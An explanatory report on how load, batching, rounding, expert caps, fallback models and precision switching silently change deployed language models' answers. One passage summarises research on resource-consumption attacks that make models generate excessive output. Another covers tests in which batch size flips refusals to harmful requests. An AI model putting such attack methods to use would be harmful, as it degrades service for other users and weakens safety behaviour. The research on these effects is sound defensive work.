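# Silent behaviour changes in deployed AI systems under resource stress

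## What counts as a silent change under resource stress?

A silent behaviour change under resource stress occurs when a deployed AI system's outputs change because it has too little computing capacity, memory, time, power or cooling for its work, and the recipient can see no error, notice or label. A chatbot might answer from a smaller model while its usual one is overloaded, or a content filter might run out of time and let a post through. The trained model itself can stay the same, because the change is in the system that runs it.

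OpenAI's Fast mode provides a mild and well-documented example of a related problem. The developer documentation page *Fast mode* describes a service that runs models up to 2.5 times faster than usual for a higher price per token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models take in and produce text). According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, a customer may get the standard service, at the standard price, if Fast mode is performing below par and the customer's traffic is also rising too quickly. The customer controls only the second condition. Suppose a company sends the same prompt to the same named model at five in the morning and at three in the afternoon, with its traffic climbing steeply both times. At five, when there is capacity to spare, it gets the fast service, but at three it may get the standard one.

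The reply then carries the value "default" in a field called service_tier. A developer can log that field, but a person using the developer's app will almost certainly never see it. Google's *Priority inference* describes a similar arrangement. Under congestion, requests beyond a customer's priority limit drop to standard processing instead of failing with an error, and a header in the response records the switch. Both companies describe a change in speed and price, not in wording, so neither case is a silent change in the full sense. Both still resemble one in that treatment depends on load and the label doesn't reach the person reading the answer.

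### The path of a request

The software that runs a hosted model, called the serving system, queues each prompt until a processor has room for it, then runs the model and returns the answer. The processor is usually a GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. The model runs in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt and stores its intermediate results in a region of memory called the KV cache, so that it does not have to compute them again. In decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. At each decoding step, the model uses the cache and its weights (the numbers that training produced) to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the serving system picks one. This step, called sampling, is usually random, weighted by the probabilities, but with the "temperature" setting at zero, the system always takes the most probable token.

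A single request would leave most of a GPU idle, so serving systems process requests together in batches. The traditional method keeps each batch fixed until its slowest request has finished. Under continuous batching, the scheduler checks for finished requests at every generation step and replaces them with waiting ones, as Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* explains. Lockwood, in *Continuous batching*, works through an example with three requests. Two of them finish prefill early and leave their results in the KV cache, which frees room for a fourth request to start. All three then decode their first token together, and one of them finishes and leaves the GPU a step later. With a fixed batch, a fourth request that arrived after step three would have waited until the end of step six.

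The requests processed alongside a given request come from other users and can change from one token to the next. Users can sometimes see the effect. Modular notes in its handbook on running models that one person's long prompt can make another person's streamed answer pause, and that systems reduce this by splitting the prompt into chunks and spreading the prefill over several steps.

Before a service sends the model's reply, other programs may search documents, call tools or run a safety check, and each step takes time. Operators often work to a latency target, a response time they have promised or set as a goal. If a check does not finish in time, the system can fail open, which lets the request through, or fail closed, which blocks it. When a model is too busy, the service can use a fallback, which may be a substitute model, a stored answer or a default value.

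Operators can also reduce the computation the model itself does. Quantisation stores the model's numbers, or computes with them, using fewer bits. A lower reasoning effort setting limits how much reasoning the model does before it answers. A mixture of experts uses less computation by design, since each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Graceful degradation is when an overloaded system deliberately gives partial results, or results that need less computation, instead of failing.

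### A definition

In this definition, x is everything the customer sends and controls (the prompt, the model's name, the settings). The resource state while the system handles the request is s (the length of the queue, the other requests in the batch, the memory and time that remain, the temperature of the chips), and the output is y. Because sampling can produce many different outputs from one x, the definition uses the probability distribution P(y | x, s). Behaviour depends on resources if this distribution changes with s while x stays the same. The change is silent if the recipient cannot observe s.

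Taken literally, that definition counts a shift from "large" to "big" as a change. A measure of size helps. One standard choice is the total variation distance between two states,

d(s, s′) = ½ Σ |P(y | x, s) − P(y | x, s′)|,

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and 1 when they have no output in common. For a system that only approves or refuses, it is simply the change in the probability of approval. For free text it can be large while the meaning stays put, so anyone who cares about quality or fairness has to score the outputs as well as compare them.

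Users who cannot see the resource state s get behaviour averaged over the states that occur when they use the system. At time of day t, this average is P(y | x, t) = Σ P(s | t) · P(y | x, s), which weights each state by how common it is at that hour. Suppose a screening system errs on 5% of cases when idle and 9% under stress (invented figures). If it is under stress for 10% of the night and 60% of the afternoon, a test run at night finds 5.4% errors, while afternoon users get 7.4%, even though the system and its name are the same.

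Seeing part of s can count as observing it. For example, a label showing that a substitute model answered is enough, even without the chip temperature. A slow reply is only weak evidence, since long prompts and bad connections also cause delays.

Whether a change counts as silent also depends on the recipient. In *Model fallback?*, a thread on the support forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user complained that the editor was answering with OpenAI's GPT-4o although they had selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Cursor's staff confirmed this and explained that Anthropic had run into trouble around the release of an updated Sonnet, so Cursor had redirected some queries for about five hours to spare users from errors. Cursor had a notice for such cases, but the episode ended before anyone switched it on. The staff member added that a disruption of this kind "usually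 goes unnoticed by most of our users". The operator had therefore admitted to a change in production that was silent for most users, even though the substitute model came from a different company.

Cursor at least knew about its change, but the people who run an AI system can be unaware too. *See when a fallback model answered*, a product note from the AI agent host Pickaxe, acknowledges that fallback had hidden provider outages from both the people who ran the agents and their users. Pickaxe then added a badge that only the operators can see. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes a more visible design for its coding assistant, Claude Code. Users can list up to three fallback models for when their chosen one is overloaded, and each substitution lasts for one turn. The answer still depends on load, but the change is not silent because the program shows a notice when it switches.

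### Look-alikes

Ordinary sampling variation is easy to mistake for a resource effect. Two different answers to the same prompt may be draws from the same distribution P(y | x, s), so a single odd reply at a busy hour does not show that resource stress changed the system's behaviour.

Model updates change the distribution for everyone, regardless of load. Names make this confusing because the same alias can refer to different models. Anthropic's alias "opus" currently leads to Opus 5.5 on the company's own interface and to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft's Foundry platform, and Anthropic tells users that these targets change over time. Using a full version name or a snapshot (a dated version whose weights the provider intends to keep fixed) avoids this problem, but neither holds s constant.

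Inputs also change. If people ask harder questions in the afternoon, average quality falls then, even though no individual prompt gets a worse answer. Some systems also switch models because of what a prompt contains. For example, Claude Code reruns a request on another model when safety classifiers flag it for certain biology or cybersecurity content. To the user this looks like overload, but the cause is the input x, and the same classifiers would check the same prompt on an idle system.

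### Three classes of cause

In a designed trade-off, an operator chooses to let behaviour depend on resources. GitHub's Copilot, another coding assistant, has an "auto" setting that picks the model partly by real-time system health and availability, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*. Cursor's rerouting is also a designed trade-off, since somebody decided that an answer from the wrong model was better than an error. These trade-offs can be public or hidden.

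Side effects of optimisation are unintended changes in outputs that occur when an operator tries to make a system faster or more economical. Batching is the main example. Many systems lack batch invariance, meaning that a request's numerical result can depend on what else is in its batch, and small numerical differences can change which token the model chooses. An operator may not know about this dependence.

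Faults are departures from what the operator intended. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A bug counts as a resource effect only if the resource state triggers it or determines which requests it affects.

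Silent changes can be sorted by intention into trade-offs, side effects and faults. Outsiders can rarely see the intention, and the same symptom can come from any of the three, but the distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. An operator can disclose a trade-off right away. Removing a side effect usually makes the system slower, and a fault has to be found before it can be fixed.

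### What a model's name leaves open

Customers mostly identify a service by the name of its model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, tested how well that name identifies the service. They studied open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so that many companies host the same one. Their data cover October to December 2025 and come from AI Ping, a service that routes requests among providers. AI Ping listed 29 providers, 23 of which offered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1.

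They describe a hosted model by its variant, provider, protocol, context window (how much text the model can handle at once), price, distribution of speeds and reliability, and by the time of measurement. Most listings for popular models were within 5% of the official price, but performance differed more between providers. On about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, routing among providers gave roughly 90% more tokens per second than going directly to the official service. Some providers handled over a million calls with fewer than 0.3% slow responses, while others had close to 5% with less traffic, though the threshold for "slow" is not public.

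Some providers failed silently by returning a success status code with an empty reply, so the customer's software could not tell a failure from a blank answer.

All this shows that the same model name can cover different services, but not that the answers differ, because Li and colleagues measured speed, price, context length and compatibility and did not score answer quality. They also did not check that every provider ran identical weights, and they warn that a host may quantise a model or route requests to a related one. Several of them work for AI Ping, a conflict of interest they declare, and a business that routes between providers benefits when providers differ.

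### Where the stress comes from

The most regular source is the working day. In the same data, requests were lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning, Beijing time, rose through working hours, peaked around 3 to 4 in the afternoon and reached a second plateau in the evening. The number of active users rose again between 9 and 11 at night without a matching rise in requests. Weekdays had sharper peaks than weekends, which Li and colleagues attribute to automated jobs. The mix of work therefore seems to change along with its volume, so a simple comparison of afternoon and night would confuse the two. These figures also measure only demand, and a provider with enough spare hardware could handle the afternoon peak without stress.

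Outages are less regular and usually more visible. On 20 November 2025, three Claude models returned more errors than usual for part of the morning, and Anthropic publicly logged each step of the repair in *Elevated errors on Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5* (2025). Users can see errors like these, so they are not silent changes. But they can cause silent changes in other companies' products if those products send their traffic to a substitute without telling users, as Cursor did.

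Both stem from a shortage of chips and data-centre space. In April, Fortune (2026) described rising GPU costs and constrained data-centre expansion across the industry, and reported that Anthropic had tightened its usage limits at peak hours. Usage limits are an open form of rationing. Whether any provider also rations quality is disputed, and Anthropic denies doing so. Heat slows the hardware itself, because a chip that gets too hot drops to a lower clock speed. This matters most in phones, vehicles and other devices with little cooling.

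Attackers can also create load deliberately. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that make a model generate far more than its task needs, either through padded reasoning that stays on topic or through output that becomes incoherent and fails to stop. In systems of agents, the extra work can build up over many steps while the final output still looks normal. Ordinary demand can also overload a service. The launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drew so much traffic, at an underestimated cost per answer, that it saturated the available computing capacity and disrupted the service. Zhang and colleagues list delay, unstable availability and higher cost as the harms to other users. Load can also change the answers only if its effects on the shared hardware alter the text that a particular user receives.

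## Why can other users' traffic change the answer to the same prompt?

Other users' traffic affects how many requests the hardware processes together, which affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. The difference is usually too small to matter, but occasionally it changes one token, and the rest of the answer then changes too. In mixture-of-experts models, requests processed together also influence which parts of the model process each token, which can change an answer far more than rounding does.

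### Why the order of addition matters

Models store numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so results that need more digits are rounded. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, is the basis for most later work on the problem. It illustrates the rounding with a decimal example that keeps three significant digits. 1,230 + 23.4 then gives 1,250, because the exact answer, 1,253.4, needs five. The rounding error depends on the order in which the computer adds the numbers. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

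Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the result. The next number above 1 that BF16 can hold is 1.0078125, so totals between 1 and about 1.0039 round down to 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves it at 1. In FP32, which uses 32 bits, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

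### How load sets the order

Running a language model involves summing very many long rows of numbers, in matrix multiplication, normalisation (rescaling a row of numbers) and attention (the step in which the model weighs the earlier text). The small GPU programs that compute these sums, called kernels, divide up the work differently for speed depending on the batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that has to add the row a, b, c, d using two processors. If the request is alone in its batch, the kernel splits the row so that neither processor sits idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, there are enough rows to keep both processors busy, so each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The last digits of the sum may differ between the two cases, even though the numbers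 being added are the same.

The load on the server sets the batch size, which determines the kernel's strategy and therefore the order of the additions. In attention, the order can also depend on how many pieces the server cuts a long prompt into, and schedulers adjust that number too.

Requests in a batch affect one another's results only through choices about how to execute the work, and no data passes between them, according to *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026). The other users' words therefore don't affect the answer.

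The usual computation of a language model contains no step in which the result depends on which GPU core finishes first, so a server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would return exactly the same answers. In the notation of the previous section, the calculation is a fixed function of x and s, and it looks random to the user because the user sees only x. Answers vary in the same way on servers that run on ordinary processors or on TPUs, Google's AI chips. An older explanation was that many GPU cores work at once and the order of the additions depends on which happens to finish first. Yuan and colleagues describe the cause partly in these terms, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage as an example of an incomplete account. It points out that repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives exactly the same bits every time.

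### From a rounding error to a different answer

A slightly different sum leads to slightly different probabilities for the next token. At temperature zero, this changes the chosen token only if the top two candidates are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, with a different hardware or batch configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the answer continued with a different word. This shift was unusually large, as the probability of the leading token typically varied by a few tenths of a percentage point in their BF16 tests.

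Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the two answers quickly diverge. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, first one at a time and then at six requests per second. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. But after a first mismatch, a second usually followed almost immediately.

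Rare flips therefore add up over a long answer. If each token has an independent probability p of flipping, the chance that an answer of n tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.05% chance of diverging, a 1,000-token reply would diverge with probability 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. A 200-token reply would diverge about 10% of the time, and a 10,000-token chain of reasoning would almost always diverge.

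The 0.05% is an illustration, but a realistic one. The system that Gond and colleagues built rechecks each token with a fixed order of addition and goes back whenever the recheck gives a different token. In one test with 4,096 answers of 512 tokens each, it went back 1,536 times, or for about 0.07% of tokens. The rate depends heavily on the text. The same model had no mismatches in one set of shorter answers, and a rate of about 0.4% on prompts taken from scientific papers.

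The effect looks larger at temperature zero than it is for most people. With sampling off, each resource state has one possible output, so a single flip raises the distance d between two states from 0 to 1. With ordinary sampling, the same rounding error shifts the probabilities slightly, and two people who send the same prompt would probably get different answers anyway. The effect matters most to people who rely on exact repetition, such as software testers and auditors, and any statistical test for load effects has to allow for it.

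### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's birthplace. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have separated later. Flips happen where the model's top two tokens are almost equally likely, so the constant rate per token used in the calculation above is only an average over many prompts.

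The company then replaced the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention with batch-invariant ones, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. Since the model, prompt and settings had not changed, this is strong evidence that the kernels caused the variation.

This evidence comes from a model that the experimenters ran themselves. Thinking Machines Lab argues that varying load is also the main reason nearly all commercial services give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. The variation itself is well documented. Zhao and colleagues cite tests by Atil and colleagues in which every hosted model gave varying outputs at settings that should have fixed them. An outsider cannot tell how much of the variation comes from batching, because a provider may also send repeated requests to different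 kinds of chip or different versions of its software.

### What a fixed order costs

A batch-invariant kernel has to use one method for every batch size, so it cannot choose the fastest method for each. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The normal kernels took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and a batch-invariant version with faster attention took 42. The company had not put much effort into optimising either batch-invariant version.

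Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode, depending on the workload. One customer's request for a repeatable answer can also slow down other customers' requests. With 11 requests running normally, the server generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

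Deterministic mode slows responses more as load grows. At 12 requests per second, the median response time was 2.15 seconds in normal mode and 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode. At 18 requests per second, it was 2.84 seconds and 10.6 seconds. An operator who wants answers that don't depend on load therefore has to give up capacity, and gives up the most when capacity is scarce.

Newer methods of making output repeatable add less overhead. LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with the fast kernels, rechecks them in groups of a fixed size and discards everything after a mismatch. More than half of the requests never need a correction. Customers can choose repeatability for individual requests, and the rest skip the checks. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second.

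CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, also keeps the fast kernels but fixes the batch size. It processes each prompt alone during prefill, then pads each decoding batch with dummy tokens to a fixed size of 256. This works because most fast kernels are position-invariant, meaning they treat every position in the batch alike as long as the total size stays fixed. One decoding step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with normal kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun.

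CoRun suits busy servers. When only one request is active, most of the computation goes into dummy tokens, and CoRun is slower than the batch-invariant kernels if it has more than 64 places to fill. It also makes requests wait behind other users' long prompts. Its guarantee covers a fixed model, software version, type of hardware and number of GPUs, so a provider would lose that guarantee by sending overflow traffic to a different kind of chip.

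Few commercial services seem to offer such guarantees. Gond and colleagues suspect the overhead is why people mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4's developers use deterministic execution for debugging and for repeatable training.

### Precision and long reasoning

Using more bits makes each rounding error smaller, so fewer near-ties flip. Yuan and colleagues tested how much this helps on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They ran each model at temperature zero in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

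The reasoning models varied most. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. Its answer length for a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. For the two non-reasoning models, the standard deviations were below 2 points for accuracy and about 120 to 210 tokens for length. In FP32, the variation on this test almost disappeared for all four models.

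With only 30 problems, a single answer changes the accuracy by 3.3 points. The 12 configurations also differ in both hardware and batch size, while load directly changes only batch size. A separate table in the same paper compares batch sizes on fixed hardware. On two A100 GPUs, the DeepSeek model solved 46.7% of the AIME problems at batch size 8, 46.7% at 16 and 36.7% at 32. On four A100s, it solved 43.3%, 53.3% and 46.7%. Batch size alone could change the score by ten points, or three problems, but not in a consistent direction.

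FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and its answers are almost as stable. Neither method keeps the order of addition constant, so a few answers still diverge.

### How neighbours can change which experts a token gets

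In the cases above, the model performs the same calculation and only the rounding differs. In a mixture-of-experts model, the serving system can let the batch change the calculation itself. A router scores the experts for each token and normally sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores. Two kinds of optimisation interfere with that choice.

One of them limits how many tokens an expert accepts. Large services often spread the experts over several GPUs, and every GPU then has to wait for the one with the most work. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, found experts that received more than seven times the average number of tokens. They cap the load at

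C = γ · tk/n,

where t is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts and γ sets how strict the cap is. Suppose 64 tokens each choose 8 of 64 experts, so that an expert receives 8 tokens on average. With γ = 1.5, each expert accepts 12. If 20 tokens choose the same expert, 8 of them have to do without it and rely on their remaining experts.

The quality of the answers depends on which tokens the experts drop. He et al. tested the open model OLMoE on eight benchmarks, where it averaged 64.0 without a cap. Under the strictest cap tested on this model, γ = 1, the average fell to 51.8 when each expert dropped the tokens that came last in the batch, but only to 61.1 when each expert dropped those with the lowest router scores. They call the second rule stable because shuffling the batch does not affect it. But a token can still lose its expert when other users' tokens score higher,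 so the answer still depends on the other requests in the batch.

Rerouting overflowing tokens lowers scores less than dropping them. When He and colleagues let these tokens use other experts on the same GPU, a version of OLMoE tuned to follow instructions scored 63.2 with a looser cap and 63.5 with no cap. The larger Mixtral model gained 0.2 points and ran 1.85 times as fast.

The cap grows with the batch under this formula, so a busier server does not automatically drop a larger share of tokens. The mix of requests matters more, since a surge of similar questions, for example, could send many tokens to the same few experts. He et al. also note that existing models often drop nothing when they serve users, so their results show the effect a cap would have rather than current practice.

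The other optimisation reduces the number of different experts that a batch uses. During decoding, a GPU spends much of its time fetching the experts' weights from memory. Each token needs only a few experts, but the tokens in a batch need different ones. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 tokens used 62% of all experts and batches of 64 used 95%. Having tokens share experts that the GPU has to fetch anyway saves time.

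*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can change how a model processes a prompt depending on the other requests in the batch. Qwen3-30B normally uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. The fastest version of the method guarantees each token only its top three experts and fills the other five places with experts that the GPU is already fetching because they are in the top three of another token in the batch. The scores below are averages over repeated runs, with batches of up to 16 requests.

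| Benchmark | Normal 8 experts | Top 3 plus shared experts | Top 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 80.4 | 80.0 | 51.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 60.2 | 58.6 | 45.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.1 | 61.2 | 37.4 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.8 | 93.5 | 91.1 |

Sharing recovers nearly all the lost quality and cuts the time spent in the expert layers by 39%. On the larger Qwen3-235B, Oncescu and colleagues guaranteed each token five experts. That cut the time by 15%, and the LiveCodeBench score fell from 68.5 to 66.1.

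The last column of the table shows the result for a request alone in its batch. It has no other requests to share experts with, so it runs on three experts. If an operator used these settings at all hours, answers would be worst when the server is quiet, such as in the middle of the night. Oncescu and colleagues suggest guaranteeing more experts when batches are small, but do not work out the details.

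A newer design could have the opposite effect. *BASE* (2026) sets a hard limit on the number of experts that the GPU fetches for the whole batch, and selects them by how much the model's output would change without them. If the limit stays the same as the batch grows, more tokens have to share the same few experts, and fewer tokens are likely to be processed by the experts that the router ranks highest for them. This would fit people's suspicion that answers get worse at peak hours.

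All these results come from research systems. Some of the work on opportunistic activation took place at Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models. This suggests commercial interest in the idea but doesn't show that any service has deployed it.

### Is a different answer a worse one?

Rounding gives little reason to expect worse answers at busy hours, which is what users usually complain about. It flips a token only when two candidates are nearly tied, so the model gives the replacement almost the same probability as the original. Both Feynman answers, for example, are right, because Queens is part of New York City. Some flips turn a correct solution into a wrong one, but others do the reverse, and over many prompts the two should roughly cancel out.

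Yuan and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek model with ordinary sampling, 64 times per AIME problem, which averages out most of the luck. In BF16 on two GPUs, it solved 54.7% at batch size 8, 54.2% at 16 and 55.1% at 32. On four GPUs, the figures were 54.9%, 55.2% and 55.1%. The ten-point swings of the single runs disappear, and accuracy does not decline as the batch grows. Token probabilities even fluctuated slightly less at larger batch sizes. These results count against the idea that rounding gets more harmful as load rises, but they don't settle the matter for every system, because a commercial service may use batches much larger than 32.

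A small change in wording can decide whether a model refuses a dangerous request or helps with it. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared small open models' answers to the same prompts at different batch sizes. In the first of four experiments, automatic scoring flagged 63 apparent changes, but Kadadekar reviewed them by hand and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In another experiment, 55 suspect cases produced 22 flips with normal kernels and none with batch-invariant ones.

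Across 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. The pattern was reversed in an experiment that varied the other requests in the batch, where 28 of 31 flips were in the unsafe direction, though the experiment detected no overall effect on safety. Neither imbalance would be likely if rounding were equally likely to flip an answer either way. But both experiments relied on automatic scoring, which had been wrong about most of the 63 cases checked by hand, and the numbers are small. Kadadekar concludes that the direction depends on the model and recommends testing refusals at the batch settings a service actually uses.

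Rounding can therefore change an individual answer, and occasionally a refusal, but it cannot by itself explain a general decline in quality at peak hours. That decline needs a cause that mostly makes answers worse, such as a tight limit on experts, a cheaper model, or a fault like the compiler bug at Anthropic whose effects depended on batch size.

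## How do serving systems spend less computation per answer when load rises?

Deliberately cheaper answers could make quality fall at busy hours, and queueing explains why an operator might choose them. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, each takes a random amount of time, and the server handles one at a time. The mean response time is then

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates in requests per second. A server that can handle 10 requests per second takes 0.2 seconds on average when 5 arrive per second, and 2 seconds when 9.5 arrive. Traffic has not quite doubled, but responses take ten times as long. A smaller model that can handle 20 requests per second would take about 0.1 seconds at the same 9.5. Real language model servers process requests in batches, so the formula gives the shape of the curve and not the actual times.

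An operator near the steep part of the curve can let requests queue, reject some of them, add capacity or spend less computation on each answer.

Adding capacity when load rises is slow. In tests reported in *FluidPD* (2026), a new worker became ready a median of 111 seconds after the decision to add it, and never in less than 100, mostly because it had to load the model's weights and prepare its software. Demand can change faster than that. *NestedFP* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) examined a day of request logs from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found one minute in which the rate ranged from 31 to 98 requests per second. In one *FluidPD* test, the wait for the first token stayed above its target even after demand had fallen, because new requests were waiting behind the backlog.

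Operators can also rearrange the GPUs they already have. *FLYING SERVING* (2026) describes a system that normally splits one copy of a model across several GPUs, which leaves more memory for long prompts. During bursts, the system switches to separate copies so that it can run more requests at once. The model still performs the same calculation, so the answers should differ only because of rounding.

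### From optional features to smaller models

Klein and colleagues described how to deliberately degrade web services in *Brownout* (2014), named after the dimming of lights when a power grid runs short. They marked some parts of a website as optional, such as the recommendations on a shop's product pages, and served them to fewer visitors as response times rose.

*Clipper* (2016) applied a similar idea to machine learning. It combines the predictions of several models, which tends to be more accurate than using one. On a busy server some predictions come late, so at the deadline Clipper combines those that have arrived. Its designers considered a late prediction worse than an inaccurate one. The result has the same form however many models contributed, so a person who sees only the prediction cannot tell whether any models were missing.

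Zhang, Elnikety and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Switching*, proposed switching to a simpler model during load spikes instead of dropping requests or buying much more hardware. They argued that users care about the accuracy of the answers they get in time. Suppose a large model is right 90% of the time but returns only 60% of its answers before the deadline, while a small one is right 80% of the time and returns 95%. The large model then gives a correct answer in time for 54% of requests, and the small one for 76%. Switching helps users as a group, but a user whom the large model would have answered in time is now more likely to get a wrong answer.

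Meta has used graceful degradation in production for years, as Meza, Gowda and colleagues (2023) explain in *Defcon*. Its engineers mark features the company can temporarily do without, such as the indicator that shows whether a message's recipient is online. On 27 October 2022, an unexpected surge coincided with Facebook's daily peak. Staff switched off one set of features at about 6:35 a.m. Pacific time and another at 7:15, then restored everything at about 8:00.

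Meza and colleagues rate the effect on users as high if a company drops requests before they reach the data centre, medium if individual services drop them, and low if the company disables features. The low rating makes sense for features that are incidental to the product. It is less reassuring for a chatbot, because the answer is the product and there may be little else to disable.

### Switching to a smaller model

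Commercial products document switching models better than any other method in this section. Claude Code, for example, uses a list of fallback models when the chosen model is overloaded. Usage limits can also trigger a switch. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that free users who reached their limit would continue with the smaller GPT-5 mini. This trigger is less directly tied to load, because the limit counts one person's messages and can be reached while the servers are idle.

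Providers also assign models by subscription plan, regardless of the time of day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), when GPT-6 launched in ChatGPT's chat tab in October, Plus and higher plans got GPT-6 Sol, while the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna.

The loss of quality from a switch depends on how much the two models differ in ability, and it can be large. Lee and colleagues, for another purpose, tested two models from the French company Mistral on MMLU Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects. Mistral Small scored 54.3%, and Mistral Nemo, the smaller model despite the names, scored 35.4%. An operator who moved traffic from Small to Nemo at peak hours would lose about 19 percentage points of accuracy on such questions.

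### Changing the numerical precision

An operator can also run the same model at lower numerical precision while the server is busy. Storing a second, quantised copy would take up memory that the server needs for requests, so researchers have looked for ways to run a single copy at either precision.

Lee and colleagues split each 16-bit weight into two 8-bit halves. The first half works as an 8-bit weight on its own, and the two halves together reproduce the original exactly. This is possible because nearly all the weights in the models they examined lie between −1.75 and 1.75, which leaves one of the 16 bits unused. They replayed a minute of scaled-down Azure traffic with a target of 33 milliseconds per token. The server missed the target for 19 seconds at 16 bits and for 8 seconds at 8 bits. When it switched between the two as load changed, it also missed for 8 seconds, but ran at 16 bits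 more than 68% of the time.

Using 8 bits reduced quality only slightly. Across four models and three reasoning benchmarks, the scores of standard 8-bit versions fell by 0.2 to 0.84 percentage points in eleven of the twelve cases and rose by 0.16 points in the other.

*MorphServe* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2025) lowers precision to 4 bits, but only for some of a model's layers at a time. It starts replacing layers with quantised versions when, for example, the KV cache is more than 85% full or requests have waited more than 100 milliseconds. Each replacement takes about 6 milliseconds and does not interrupt decoding, so a reply can begin on the full model and continue on a mixture of full-precision and quantised layers.

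Depending on the settings, scores for summaries and reading comprehension fell by 0.11% to 3.82%, compared with 2.34% to 9.47% for a model that stayed at 4 bits. The first range averages over quiet and busy periods, so scores for answers generated at peak load probably fell further.

*NestMSQ* (Kurz, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of quality under load. Its system also varies the precision of the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs. The system generates tokens with 16-bit activations if at most 32 requests are decoding and no new prompt is being read in the same step, and with fewer bits otherwise. A single new prompt is therefore enough to lower the precision used to compute the next token in every other user's answer.

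The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, with several requests running at once.

| Setting | MATH-500, 8 requests | GSM8K, 32 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits throughout | 45.8% | 85.7% |
| 4-bit weights, 4-bit activations | 27.4% | 70.6% |
| 4-bit weights, activations switch between 4 and 16 bits | 38.2% | 75.6% |
| 8 bits while reading prompts, then 4-bit weights with mostly 16-bit activations | 44.0% | 83.7% |

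In the third row, the system generated 98% to 99% of tokens with 16-bit activations on MATH-500, but only about three quarters on GSM8K, where more requests were competing. On MATH-500, the accuracy that switching recovered rose almost in proportion to the share of tokens generated with 16-bit activations. More traffic would therefore push the score from 38.2% towards 27.4%, even with the same model and prompts.

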